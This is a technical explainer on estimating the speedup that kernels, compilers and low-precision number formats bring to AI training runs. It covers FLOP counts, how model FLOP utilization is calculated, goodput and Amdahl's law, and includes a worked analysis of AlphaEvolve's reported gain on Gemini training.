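# Estimating how much kernels, compilers and number formats speed up AI training

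## What sets the speed of a training run

The low-level software that connects a model's mathematics to the chips consists of kernels, the small programs that do arithmetic on a chip; compilers, which turn model code into kernels; and number formats, which determine how a chip stores and multiplies values. Engineers work on all three to make training faster and cheaper. It is hard to tell from published figures how much they have gained, because the figures use different measures: the speed of a single kernel, the share of a chip's rated peak speed, the hours a run took, or the arithmetic saved.

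The work in a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. A chip's speed is rated in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, says in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) that training a leading model takes tens to hundreds of yottaflops, which is 10²⁵ FLOP and up. Its H100 chip has a rated peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the usual 16-bit format. One H100 at full rated speed would need more than 300 years to do 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers use thousands of chips at once, and most of the difficulty is in keeping them busy.

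### One training step

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeats one step many thousands of times, and Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online book about training on many chips, divides that step into three parts. In the forward pass, the software feeds a batch of text through the model's layers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each next token. The average error of these predictions is the loss. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which is how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Finally, a rule called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust all the parameters.

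Nearly all the arithmetic in a training run is matrix multiplication, which is easy to count. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, one to compute the gradient of the layer's parameters and one to compute the gradient passed to the layer before it. This adds 4 FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

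### Why chips sit idle

A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units, and most numbers are stored in a large, relatively slow memory beside those units. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, compares two times for any operation. The compute time is the operation's FLOP divided by the chip's FLOP/s, and the memory time is the bytes it has to move divided by the memory's bandwidth in bytes per second. If the chip can overlap computation and data movement perfectly, the operation takes as long as the longer of the two.

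An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it needs to do around 300 FLOP for each byte it loads to keep its arithmetic units busy. A big matrix multiplication can reach that ratio if the chip's share of the batch is at least roughly 300 tokens, because the chip loads the parameters once and uses them for every token. Many other operations do far less work per byte. A dot product of two long vectors, for example, takes about half a FLOP per byte, so memory bandwidth limits the H100 to fewer than 2 trillion FLOP/s, under 0.2% of its peak. Such operations contribute almost nothing to a run's FLOP total but can still take up a good deal of its time.

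Chips also wait on each other. In the simplest way of dividing the work, every chip holds a full copy of the parameters and processes its own part of the batch, and then the chips add up their gradients so that the copies stay identical. The size of that exchange depends on the number of parameters, not on how many tokens each chip has processed. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from How To Scale Your Model, calculates that on Google's TPU v5p chip the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic when each chip has fewer than about 2,550 tokens, if the chips use their links along a single dimension. Spreading a fixed batch over more chips eventually runs into this limit.

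Memory can also fill up during training. The usual remedy is recomputation, in which the software discards some intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. The chip then executes more operations than the model's mathematics requires.

### What kernels, compilers and number formats change

NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* defines a kernel as a function that the host, the computer's ordinary processor, can launch on the graphics chip (GPU). Many threads execute it in parallel. Two kernels can perform the same multiplications at very different speeds. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a plain matrix-multiplication kernel had neighbouring threads reading from scattered memory addresses. Reassigning the threads so that neighbours read adjacent addresses made the kernel ten times faster.

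A kernel can also combine several operations, which programmers call fusion. FlashAttention is the best-known example. Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, produces a very large table of scores. A basic implementation writes this table to slow memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in pieces small enough for the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, without ever storing the whole table. It recomputes the scores in the backward pass, so it executes more FLOP than the basic version but still runs faster.

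Writing kernels by hand takes rare skill, but a compiler can do part of the job. For example, one simple function leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces each negative input x with a constant times eˣ − 1. A naive implementation runs the comparison, exponential, subtraction, multiplication and final selection as five separate kernels, each of which reads from memory and writes its result back. The compiler in PyTorch, a widely used framework for writing models, produces a single kernel that loads each number once, performs all five operations and stores the result once. Turnansky (2026) explains in *Why is pytorch compile so fast?* that the compiler finds and groups such chains of dependent operations without the programmer's help.

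Number formats change the arithmetic itself. A floating-point number has a sign bit, some bits for its size and some for its precision. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, has 8 bits for size and 7 for precision. One common version of FP8 has 4 and 3. FP4 can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so software stores a scale factor with every small block of numbers to stretch or shrink that range as needed. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, peak speed is twice as high for FP8 as for BF16, and four or six times as high for FP4, depending on the chip model. Smaller formats also reduce the number of bytes to move. However, they introduce rounding error in every multiplication, which can slow learning or make a run fail.

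### Splitting a speedup into factors

One formula connects all this. The time T that a run takes to reach a given loss is

**T = F / (n × P × u)**

F is the number of FLOP that the model's mathematics requires to reach that loss. The run uses n chips, each with a peak throughput of P, the highest FLOP/s in the chip's specification for the number format in use. The last term, u, is the model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of that peak that goes into required operations. F excludes recomputed operations, so time spent on them lowers u.

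*Performance metrics*, in the documentation for the open-source training library MaxText, gives the same relation for a fixed number of tokens. Fixing the loss is stricter, because if a new format made the model learn slightly less from each token, a formula based on tokens would reflect the faster arithmetic but not the reduced learning. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) used an earlier version of the calculation, with a single measured rate of 163 trillion FLOP/s per chip in place of P × u. This gave a training time of 84 days on 3,072 chips. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) rearranges the formula to estimate F from the other terms, with 30% as a reasonable default for u.

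The DeepMind textbook estimates how long training Llama 3 70B would take on 18,823 TPU v5p chips, each with a peak of 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at 50% utilization. Dividing the run's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the product of these three numbers gives about 1.46 million seconds, or 17 days.

Half the peak is optimistic for many real runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% of the BF16 peak for steady pretraining on NVIDIA's B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after restarts. The lower figure is the relevant one for calendar time, which also includes any hours when no step ran. A ceiling of 100% is unrealistic too. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), large matrix multiplications timed on their own reached 90% of the advertised peak on the chips in Perlmutter and 65% on those in Frontier, both American supercomputers.

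With the number of chips held fixed, the speedup from an old set-up to a new one is a product of three ratios:

**T(old) / T(new) = [F(old) / F(new)] × [P(new) / P(old)] × [u(new) / u(old)]**

A fall in F is a FLOP saving, because training needs fewer operations to reach the same model quality. A rise in P × u is a throughput gain, because the same hardware delivers more useful FLOP/s. A faster number format raises P, and better kernels and compilers raise u.

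Here is an invented run on 5,000 chips, to which engineers make three changes one after another.

| Set-up | F (FLOP) | P (FLOP/s per chip) | u | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, in BF16 | 3.60 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.40 | 500 hours |
| Better kernels | 3.60 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.50 | 400 hours |
| Switch to FP8 | 3.78 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.35 | 300 hours |
| Better optimizer | 3.02 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.35 | 240 hours |

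The kernels do the same operations 1.25 times as fast. The move to FP8 changes P, u and F. It doubles P, but u drops from 0.50 to 0.35 because u is measured against the doubled P and parts of the step gain little or nothing from the format (operations that stay in 16 bits, exchanges between chips, the optimizer update). Rounding error also means that the model needs 5% more tokens to reach the same loss, which raises F by 5%. Overall, FP8 makes the run 1.33 times as fast. The better optimizer then removes a fifth of the FLOP.

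Overall, the run is 2.08 times as fast, which is the product of the ratios for F (1.19), P (2) and u (0.875). Utilization fell even though the kernels got better, so anyone who looked only at the MFU would conclude that the software had got worse.

The 5% in the example is an assumption, and for 4-bit formats it may be too optimistic. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a trillion tokens each with a 4-bit recipe that they believe is the best yet at that scale. The models finished with a training loss just under 0.81% and 1.2% above their BF16 counterparts. Closing even a small gap in loss can take many more tokens. When NVIDIA compared two 4-bit formats on an 8-billion-parameter model, one ended about 2.5% above the BF16 loss and the other about 1.5%, and the worse one needed 36% more tokens to match the other's loss. The number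 of extra tokens needed to close a given gap surely varies with the model and the length of the run. Still, the comparison suggests that a format's effect on F can cancel a noticeable part of what it adds to P.

### What a count of operations leaves out

Three terms from research on the pace of AI all refer to F.

*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

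The *compute-equivalent gain* from an improvement is the factor by which compute would have to increase to get the same result without it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) sets out this measure, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute, because the same improvement can produce a larger gain in a large run than in a small one.

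The research organisation Epoch AI defines *effective compute* as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a method three times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Researchers disagree about what belongs under the first of these headings, but the usual measurements leave out training time. Ho and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Gundlach and colleagues count the compute that each method needs to reach a fixed loss. A kernel that halves the length of a run therefore changes neither result.

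Cost and calendar time depend on all three factors. The invented run needed 2.5 million chip-hours before the engineers' changes and 1.2 million after them, so at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, its cost falls from $5 million to $2.4 million. Measured by FLOP count alone, the gain would be a factor of 1.19. The new kernels would show no gain, and the switch to FP8 would appear as a 5% loss, even though it shortened the run by 100 hours.

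## Measuring how much of the hardware a training run uses

Better kernels and compilers raise u, the model FLOP utilization (MFU), so any estimate of their benefit depends on measuring u well. Engineers calculate u, since no instrument on the chip measures it. They multiply the FLOP that the model's mathematics requires for each token by the number of tokens the run processes per second, then divide by the combined peak throughput of its chips. Lockwood, who keeps online notes on AI infrastructure, traces the measure to Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model.

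### Calculating MFU

Each parameter needs 2 FLOP per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass, which makes 6N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of the Earth's surface, uses the same count and treats operations such as normalization as a small remainder.

Attention needs a term of its own, because it multiplies data from one token by data from another and N counts only parameters. In each layer, the model scores a token against every token in the sequence and then uses the scores to form a weighted sum. Take a sequence of S tokens and a model of width d, meaning that d numbers represent each token. Scoring and summing each cost 2Sd FLOP per token in the forward pass and twice that in the backward pass. Over L layers this comes to 12LSd. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) restates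 PaLM's formula, which is equivalent to:

**FLOP per token = 6N + 12LSd**

**MFU = (FLOP per token × tokens per second) / (n × P)**

As before, n is the number of chips and P is the peak throughput of each.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) applies the count to a model with 8.03 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, on sequences of 8,192 tokens. It leaves out the 0.53 billion parameters of the input embedding because looking up a token in that table involves no multiplication. The other parameters need 45.0 billion FLOP per token, and attention needs 12.9 billion. At an assumed speed of 8,000 tokens per second, one H100 training this model would deliver 463 trillion useful FLOP/s, or 47% of its 989 trillion peak.

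MFU is proportional to tokens per second when the model, chips and sequence length are fixed. MaxText equivalently expresses MFU as the step time at peak speed divided by the measured step time. At 25% MFU, a step takes four times as long as it would at peak speed.

### Counting recomputed operations

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chip executes, including recomputation. Full recomputation repeats the whole forward pass, which raises the count from 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token and makes HFU a third higher than MFU. The Megatron-LM paper's estimate of 84 days uses the count of 8. Its measured rate of 163 trillion FLOP/s per chip is an HFU of 52% on NVIDIA's A100, which has a peak of 312 trillion, but an MFU of about 39%.

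HFU can stay flat while training gets much faster. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) timed a 530-billion-parameter model on 280 A100s. A step took 49.05 seconds with full recomputation. It took 37.83 seconds when they recomputed only the part of attention that takes a lot of memory to store but few operations to redo, and spread more of the stored data across chips. MFU rose from about 43% to 56%, in line with the 30% gain in speed. HFU was about 58% before the change, calculated by multiplying the old MFU by 8/6, and 57% after.

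The operation count also understates the time that recomputation adds. In one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, the forward pass accounted for a third of the operations but took 7.7 of the 19.6 milliseconds, so repeating it added 39% to the time instead of the expected 33%.

### Llama 3.1 405B from public figures

Outsiders can estimate utilization without a run's logs if they know its total FLOP and its total chip-hours. Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This matches 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, so it leaves out attention. Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. (The card's larger figure of 39.3 million hours covers three models.) At 989 trillion FLOP/s, 30.84 million hours have room for 1.10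 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

**3.8 × 10²⁵ / 1.10 × 10²⁶ = 35%**

Meta reported hardware utilization of 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384 chips, both with sequences of 8,192 tokens, and 38% on 16,384 chips with sequences of 131,072 tokens.

Part of the gap arises because 6N leaves out attention. NVIDIA's recipe for training this model counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than 6N gives. Using that count raises the estimate from 35% to 38%. Meta's figures almost certainly include attention. On the longest sequences, attention adds roughly two-thirds to 6N even on a conservative count. If Meta had ignored it, the 38% it reported for those sequences would mean the chips were running at more than 60% of peak, far above their utilization on short sequences.

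Idle time explains much of the rest. Meta's percentages appear to cover only the time when training steps were running, while the model card counts all the GPU time training required. During 54 days of the run, 466 interruptions stopped the job, 419 of them unexpected. Meta says it spent more than 90% of elapsed time on useful training. Dividing 38% by a share between 90% and 100% gives 38–42%, which is within Meta's range.

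The chip-hours may include the fine-tuning that followed pretraining, which the FLOP budget does not cover. Meta also trained on about 800 billion tokens in longer sequences, which needed more attention arithmetic than the extra 9% allows for. Still, the two published figures are compatible, since utilization was roughly 35% averaged over all chip-hours and 41% while training steps were running.

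### Choices that change the figure

Two engineers with the same logs can report very different utilization, depending on how they calculate it. The table compares calculation methods for the 8-billion-parameter model at 8,000 tokens per second on an H100.

| Method | FLOP per token (billions) | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of attention counted | 51.5 | 989 | 42% |
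| All of attention counted | 57.9 | 989 | 47% |
| Attention left out | 45.0 | 989 | 36% |
| Half of attention, sparse BF16 peak or dense FP8 peak | 51.5 | 1,979 | 21% |
| Half of attention, best achievable speed as the peak | 51.5 | 794.5 | 52% |
| Half of attention, full recomputation included (HFU) | 68.6 | 989 | 56% |

A language model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so half of the attention scores are unnecessary and an efficient kernel skips them. *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a coding model, therefore halves the attention term to 6LSd, while PaLM's formula keeps all of it. MaxText's developers used the full count until they changed their code. By their estimate, attention takes around 10% of the FLOP at 8,000 tokens per sequence but may take around 90% at 128,000, where halving the term changes MFU by nearly a factor of two. Attention's share is also larger in small models.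 In *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on training software developed with AI, it was 18.8% for a 500-million-parameter model and 26.5% for a 130-million-parameter one, both at 4,096 tokens. Reflection, the company behind Beam, left attention out of its MFU. Beam's tokens attend only to their own document, which kept attention to about 2% of the FLOP.

Another source of confusion is which peak throughput to divide by. NVIDIA often quotes a chip's throughput "with sparsity", which assumes that half of the parameters are zeros in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Ordinary training does not use this feature. The cloud company CoreWeave tells its customers to divide by the dense peak, which is half the sparse one. For example, NVIDIA specifies 360,000 trillion sparse BF16 FLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, or 5,000 trillion per chip, so the right divisor is 2,500 trillion per chip.

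The number format matters as much. An H100's dense peak is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, so the MFU of DeepSeek-V3, which trained largely in FP8, is twice as high when calculated from the BF16 peak as from the FP8 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the throughput of its 4-bit runs by the BF16 peak and calls the result "BF16 MFU". This is a fair way to compare training speed, but it does not measure how fully the runs use the 4-bit arithmetic units, and it could exceed 100%.

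A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, but sends each token through only a few of them, so only the active parameters are used in the arithmetic for that token. MFU should therefore be calculated from the active count. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Using the total would raise its calculated MFU from 21% to 450%, which is obviously wrong, but the same mistake could go unnoticed in a model with fewer experts. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses the total when it lacks the active count.

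Finally, chips often run below the clock speed that their rated peak assumes, to stay within power and temperature limits. The H100's rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s assumes 1,830 MHz. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1,352 MHz during a long series of large matrix multiplications. At that clock speed, the chip cannot exceed 74% of its rated peak, however good the kernel is. Meta saw Llama 3's training throughput vary by 1–2% over the day as midday heat affected clock speeds.

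Some engineers therefore divide by the best speed a chip achieves in practice. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports its 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100 both as 56% of the rated peak and as 70% of the 794.5 trillion achievable in matrix multiplication. The second figure better indicates how much room is left for improvement, but it is not comparable with anyone else's MFU.

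### What the chip's own counters measure

The "GPU utilization" that most monitoring tools display is the share of time during which at least one kernel is running, as CoreWeave explains. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory can therefore score close to 100%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that MFU, by contrast, drops in that situation because it depends only on the model's architecture and the tokens processed.

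A more informative counter records how often the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, are active. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, turn it into a measure called overall FLOP utilization (OFU):

**OFU = share of cycles with active tensor cores × (actual clock speed / maximum clock speed)**

OFU requires no knowledge of the model and no change to the training code. A two-week review of several internal NVIDIA clusters showed a practical need for it. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU, and the average training MFU was about 20%, below the 35–50% considered healthy.

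Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on isolated matrix multiplications, with 500 random sizes for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. The mean error ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, and OFU was usually too high, mainly because of padding. Kernels cut matrices into tiles of fixed size and fill incomplete tiles with zeros, and the counter includes multiplications by those zeros as work. After a correction for padding, OFU was within 2 points of the true utilization in 95–100% of the tests for each combination.

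OFU and MFU agreed much less closely in production. Across 608 training jobs on H100s, their averages were almost identical, at 25.0% for OFU and 25.1% for MFU. But for individual jobs the two differed by an average of 6.2 points, about a quarter of the typical value, and their correlation was only 0.53. Pedersen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 in the abstract, but that figure excludes 82 jobs whose training software had miscounted FLOP.

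The software did miscount FLOPs in some jobs. For one mixture-of-experts job on 288 chips, it reported an MFU of 54% while OFU was 26%. It had counted FLOPs as if the experts worked on vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed these to 512. The corrected MFU was 18%, still about 7 points below OFU, so faulty FLOP counts cannot explain all of the disagreement. The gap between MFU and OFU was smaller for larger jobs. Groups of jobs on 768 or more chips had average differences below 5 points, while jobs on 16 chips differed by about 12.

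Counters also include recomputation, so OFU is closer to HFU than to MFU. When NVIDIA trained a model to generate images and video, the software reported 26% and OFU was 34%. Pedersen and colleagues consider the software's formula flawed because it left out the repeated forward pass, and including that pass raised its figure to 33%. By the standard definition, however, 26% is the correct MFU and 33% is the HFU.

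OFU looks most useful for following one job over time and catching sudden waste. Low readings on a robotics model running on 256 H100s led engineers to a debugging option left on by mistake, and removing it raised OFU by a factor of 2.5. In a month-long pretraining effort on 6,144 GB200s, the per-job averages of OFU and MFU had a correlation of 0.977 across 174 jobs. Engineers there sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats to BF16 alone. Throughput hardly changed, but both measures rose because BF16 has a lower peak throughput.

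### Goodput

A run with a high MFU can still waste much of the time its developer pays for. Goodput is the share of that time that advances the model. If g stands for goodput and u is the average MFU over the steps that ran, the formula for a run's duration becomes:

**T = F / (n × P × u × g)**

Reflection measures goodput as the time spent on steps that remain in the final training history, divided by the run's total duration, so work lost to a crash does not count. Beam's goodput was 77.0% over 21.9 days of pretraining. The run recovered 103 times, with a median of 9.7 minutes until the first new step, and other uses of the cluster took 1.7 days. After a restart, the run typically needed another 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal MFU, which lowers the average MFU but not the goodput.

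Multiplying the average MFU of 18% by the goodput of 77% gives about 14% of peak for the whole run. Reflection also published the number of tokens, which allows a direct check. Six times 23.4 billion active parameters times 23.8 trillion tokens is 13% of the operations that 6,144 chips could have done at peak in 21.9 days. For the last fifth of the steps, engineers relaunched the job with better failure detection and a different checkpoint schedule, among other fixes. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, enough to make training 26% faster at the same MFU.

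Checkpoints are saved copies of the model from which a run can restart. A failure loses the work done since the last checkpoint, on average half an interval, but saving more often takes more time because each save pauses training. A PyTorch blog post by Meta engineers gives formulas for both losses and an example with three failures a day and a 15-second pause per save. By those formulas, the best interval is about 15 minutes, and the two losses together take about 3% of the day. According to the same post, effective training time passed 90% for Meta's offline training by the end of 2025. ByteDance's ByteRobust system reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

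Google extends the idea from single runs to its whole fleet of TPUs. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2026) defines ML Productivity Goodput as the product of three ratios. Scheduling goodput is the chip-time during which jobs have all the chips they need at once, divided by the fleet's total chip-time. Runtime goodput is the fraction of that time that produces progress saved in a checkpoint. Program goodput is the time the arithmetic would take at peak speed, divided by the time it actually takes. This ratio is close to MFU because Google counts the arithmetic before the compiler changes anything. If the three ratios were, for example, 95%, 90% and 40%, their product would be about 34%.

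Splitting the measure this way shows where the waste is. Scheduling goodput was already above 95% for jobs of every size, so there was little left to gain there. Program goodput showed that many expensive jobs were waiting on communication between chips. Google broke up the exchanges and ran them alongside the arithmetic, which multiplied throughput by up to 1.38 and brought a 500-billion-parameter model to 72% of peak on 1,024 chips. Wongpanich and colleagues also found that program goodput tends to be low when a new chip arrives and to rise as its software matures. An early comparison between two generations of chips may therefore understate the newer one's performance. They do not disclose the overall product for the fleet, so outsiders cannot tell how efficient the fleet is.

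### Making utilization claims comparable

A utilization claim needs at least these details before anyone can set it beside another:

- the FLOP counted per token, including which parameters count, how much of attention, and whether recomputation is in the total
- the peak in FLOP/s, with the chip and number format it belongs to and confirmation that it is the dense figure
- the model, sequence length, number of chips and tokens per second
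- the period the figure covers (steady steps, all steps or all paid time), with goodput if it leaves out idle time

Reflection's account of Beam covers nearly all of this, but few comparisons between software packages do. *ForgeTrain* compares its MFU on Huawei's Ascend chips with the throughput that Huawei's MindSpeed software logs, but ForgeTrain's developers could not confirm that MindSpeed counts FLOP in the same way. For TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* calculates utilization using only the time when FLOP-carrying operations were active, so gaps between them do not lower the score. Reporting tokens per second over a stated period avoids both problems when the model, sequence length and chips are the same. Together with the other details, it also lets readers recalculate utilization by whichever convention they prefer.

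## Measuring what a kernel or compiler adds to a training run

MFU describes a run as a whole. If it rises from 40% to 44% after a software update, the cause could be a new attention kernel, a newer compiler, a larger batch or cooler weather. To credit one change with the gain, engineers have to compare two runs that differ only in that change.

### A fair comparison

Both runs need the same chips at the same power limit, the same model, batch size and sequence length, the same data in the same order, and the same number format, which is easy to overlook. If a new kernel multiplies in 16 bits and the old one used 32, some of the speedup comes from the format rather than the new code.

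The choice of baseline can affect a measured speedup as much as the kernel does. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained the small version of the language model GPT-2 on eight A100s in 9.5 days with Hugging Face's code, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. The speedup is 3.5× over Hugging Face's code but 1.7× over Megatron-LM, so a team that already used Megatron-LM could expect only the smaller gain.

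The first steps of a run are slow because the software is still compiling kernels, trying out settings and reserving memory. Engineers leave these steps out when they measure the steady step time. But the developer still pays for them, and a run like Beam, which recovered from 103 interruptions, may repeat some of this work many times.

Measuring small gains also takes many timings. Meta's training throughput varied by 1–2% over the day with the temperature, which is enough to hide a 1% improvement or be mistaken for one. If independent timings of the same software have a standard deviation of 1.5%, engineers would need about 70 timings of each version to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.25 percentage points. Alternating between the versions also helps, because a slow drift then affects both equally.

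In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) compared a new attention kernel with an existing one. They entered the existing kernel twice to check repeatability, ran the three entries in all six possible orders and took the median. They also listed the power limit and the compiler versions. They used a newer compiler than the existing kernel's developers had, and that kernel's best speed was 1.9% below the published one.

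Finally, the loss has to match between the two runs, because a kernel can be fast by computing something slightly different. Engineers plot both losses against the number of tokens and check that the curves coincide. The losses will not agree to the last digit, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In the GPT-2 comparison, all three small models reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 18.2.

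One experiment by Dao and colleagues meets nearly all these conditions. They trained the language model BERT-large to a fixed accuracy, from the same starting parameters, with their own code and with the NVIDIA code that held the speed record in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Over ten runs each on eight A100s, NVIDIA's code took 20.0 ± 1.5 minutes and theirs took 17.4 ± 1.4, a speedup of 1.15×. If the ranges are standard deviations, the gap of 2.6 minutes is about four times its standard error. Large developers usually time a few hundred steps and compare losses on a shorter run, because few can afford to train the same large model twenty times.

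### From the kernel's speedup to the run's

A kernel affects only part of each step. Let f be the share of the step time that the old kernel takes, and let s be the factor by which the new kernel is faster. If the old step took time T, the unaffected part still takes (1 − f)T, and the affected part shrinks from fT to fT/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

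**speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

| Share of time affected (f) | Kernel 1.23× as fast | Kernel 2× as fast | Kernel takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01× | 1.03× | 1.05× |
| 20% | 1.04× | 1.11× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.10× | 1.33× | 2.00× |

The last column is the maximum speedup for the whole run, 1 / (1 − f). Optimizing a kernel that takes 5% of the time can make the run at most about 5% faster.

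The fraction of the run's time that the new kernel saves, r, is f × (1 − 1/s). Outsiders can turn this around to work out how much time a kernel must have taken:

**f = r / (1 − 1/s)**

When several kernels change at once, each has its own share f and speedup s. The overall speedup is 1 divided by the sum of all the f/s terms, with s = 1 for whatever did not change.

The share f must be a share of time, not of operations, and must count only time that the rest of the step waits for. If a kernel runs at the same time as a longer data exchange between chips, speeding up the kernel doesn't shorten the step.

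The law can also underestimate a gain, because it holds the rest of the step fixed. A kernel that uses less memory may let engineers switch off recomputation or process more tokens per chip, and both speed up other parts of the step. A calculation from f and s is therefore a good check on a claimed speedup, but it cannot replace timing the whole step.

### AlphaEvolve: a 23% faster kernel and a 1% shorter run

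In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, applied the system to a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's main family of language models.

The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the fastest tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the other operations in the kernel. Google's engineers had written rules for choosing the tile size, and AlphaEvolve rewrote them. The researchers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, had AlphaEvolve optimize the rules on half of them and tested the result on the other half, timing every run on real TPUs. The rules affect only how the kernel divides the work, so the mathematical operation stays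 the same.

The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-written ones did, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. With s = 1.23 and r = 0.01, the kernel must have taken 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5.3%, of the training time. If "23% faster" means 23% less time, the share is 4.3%. Rounding adds more uncertainty than this ambiguity, because a reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which gives a share between 2.7% and 8%. The 23% is also an average over matrix shapes, and Gemini's training may spend most of its time on shapes that gained more or less.

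Matrix multiplication makes up nearly all the arithmetic in training. Since this kernel accounts for only about 5% of training time, most of Gemini's multiplications presumably go through other kernels or through code that the compiler generates. On these numbers, even a kernel that took no time would have made training only about 1.06 times as fast.

Novikov and colleagues do not explain how they got the 1%. They may have timed whole training steps, or they may have multiplied the kernel's gain by its share of the time, in which case working backwards from the 1% only recovers the share they started with. The claim is still stronger than most, because specialists wrote the baseline and Google uses the new rules in production. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day run by one day.

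The announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same two numbers. It also reports a speedup of up to 32.5% for a FlashAttention kernel. According to the white paper, that kernel belonged to a model used for inference (running a finished model) on GPUs, so the speedup is not a second training gain, though the announcement lists it under a heading that covers both training and inference. The kernel became 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster.

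Later publications have not updated the training figure. Google Cloud repeats the 23% and the 1% in its product description. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, has no new number for Gemini's training but reports much larger gains at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast.

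By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a run requires speeding up parts that take at least half of its time, and a fourfold gain requires speeding up parts that take at least three-quarters. AlphaEvolve must therefore have altered much more than one kernel in these cases, or the original code left a lot of room for improvement. Klarna's better model quality also suggests changes to the model or the training method. Without a description of the baselines, nobody can tell how much of these gains came from faster code and how much from fewer operations.

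### FlashAttention's four versions

FlashAttention, a kernel that speeds up attention without changing what attention computes, is a better-documented case. Its developers have revised it for three generations of NVIDIA chips. Whether it counts as algorithmic progress depends on the definition, as discussed later.

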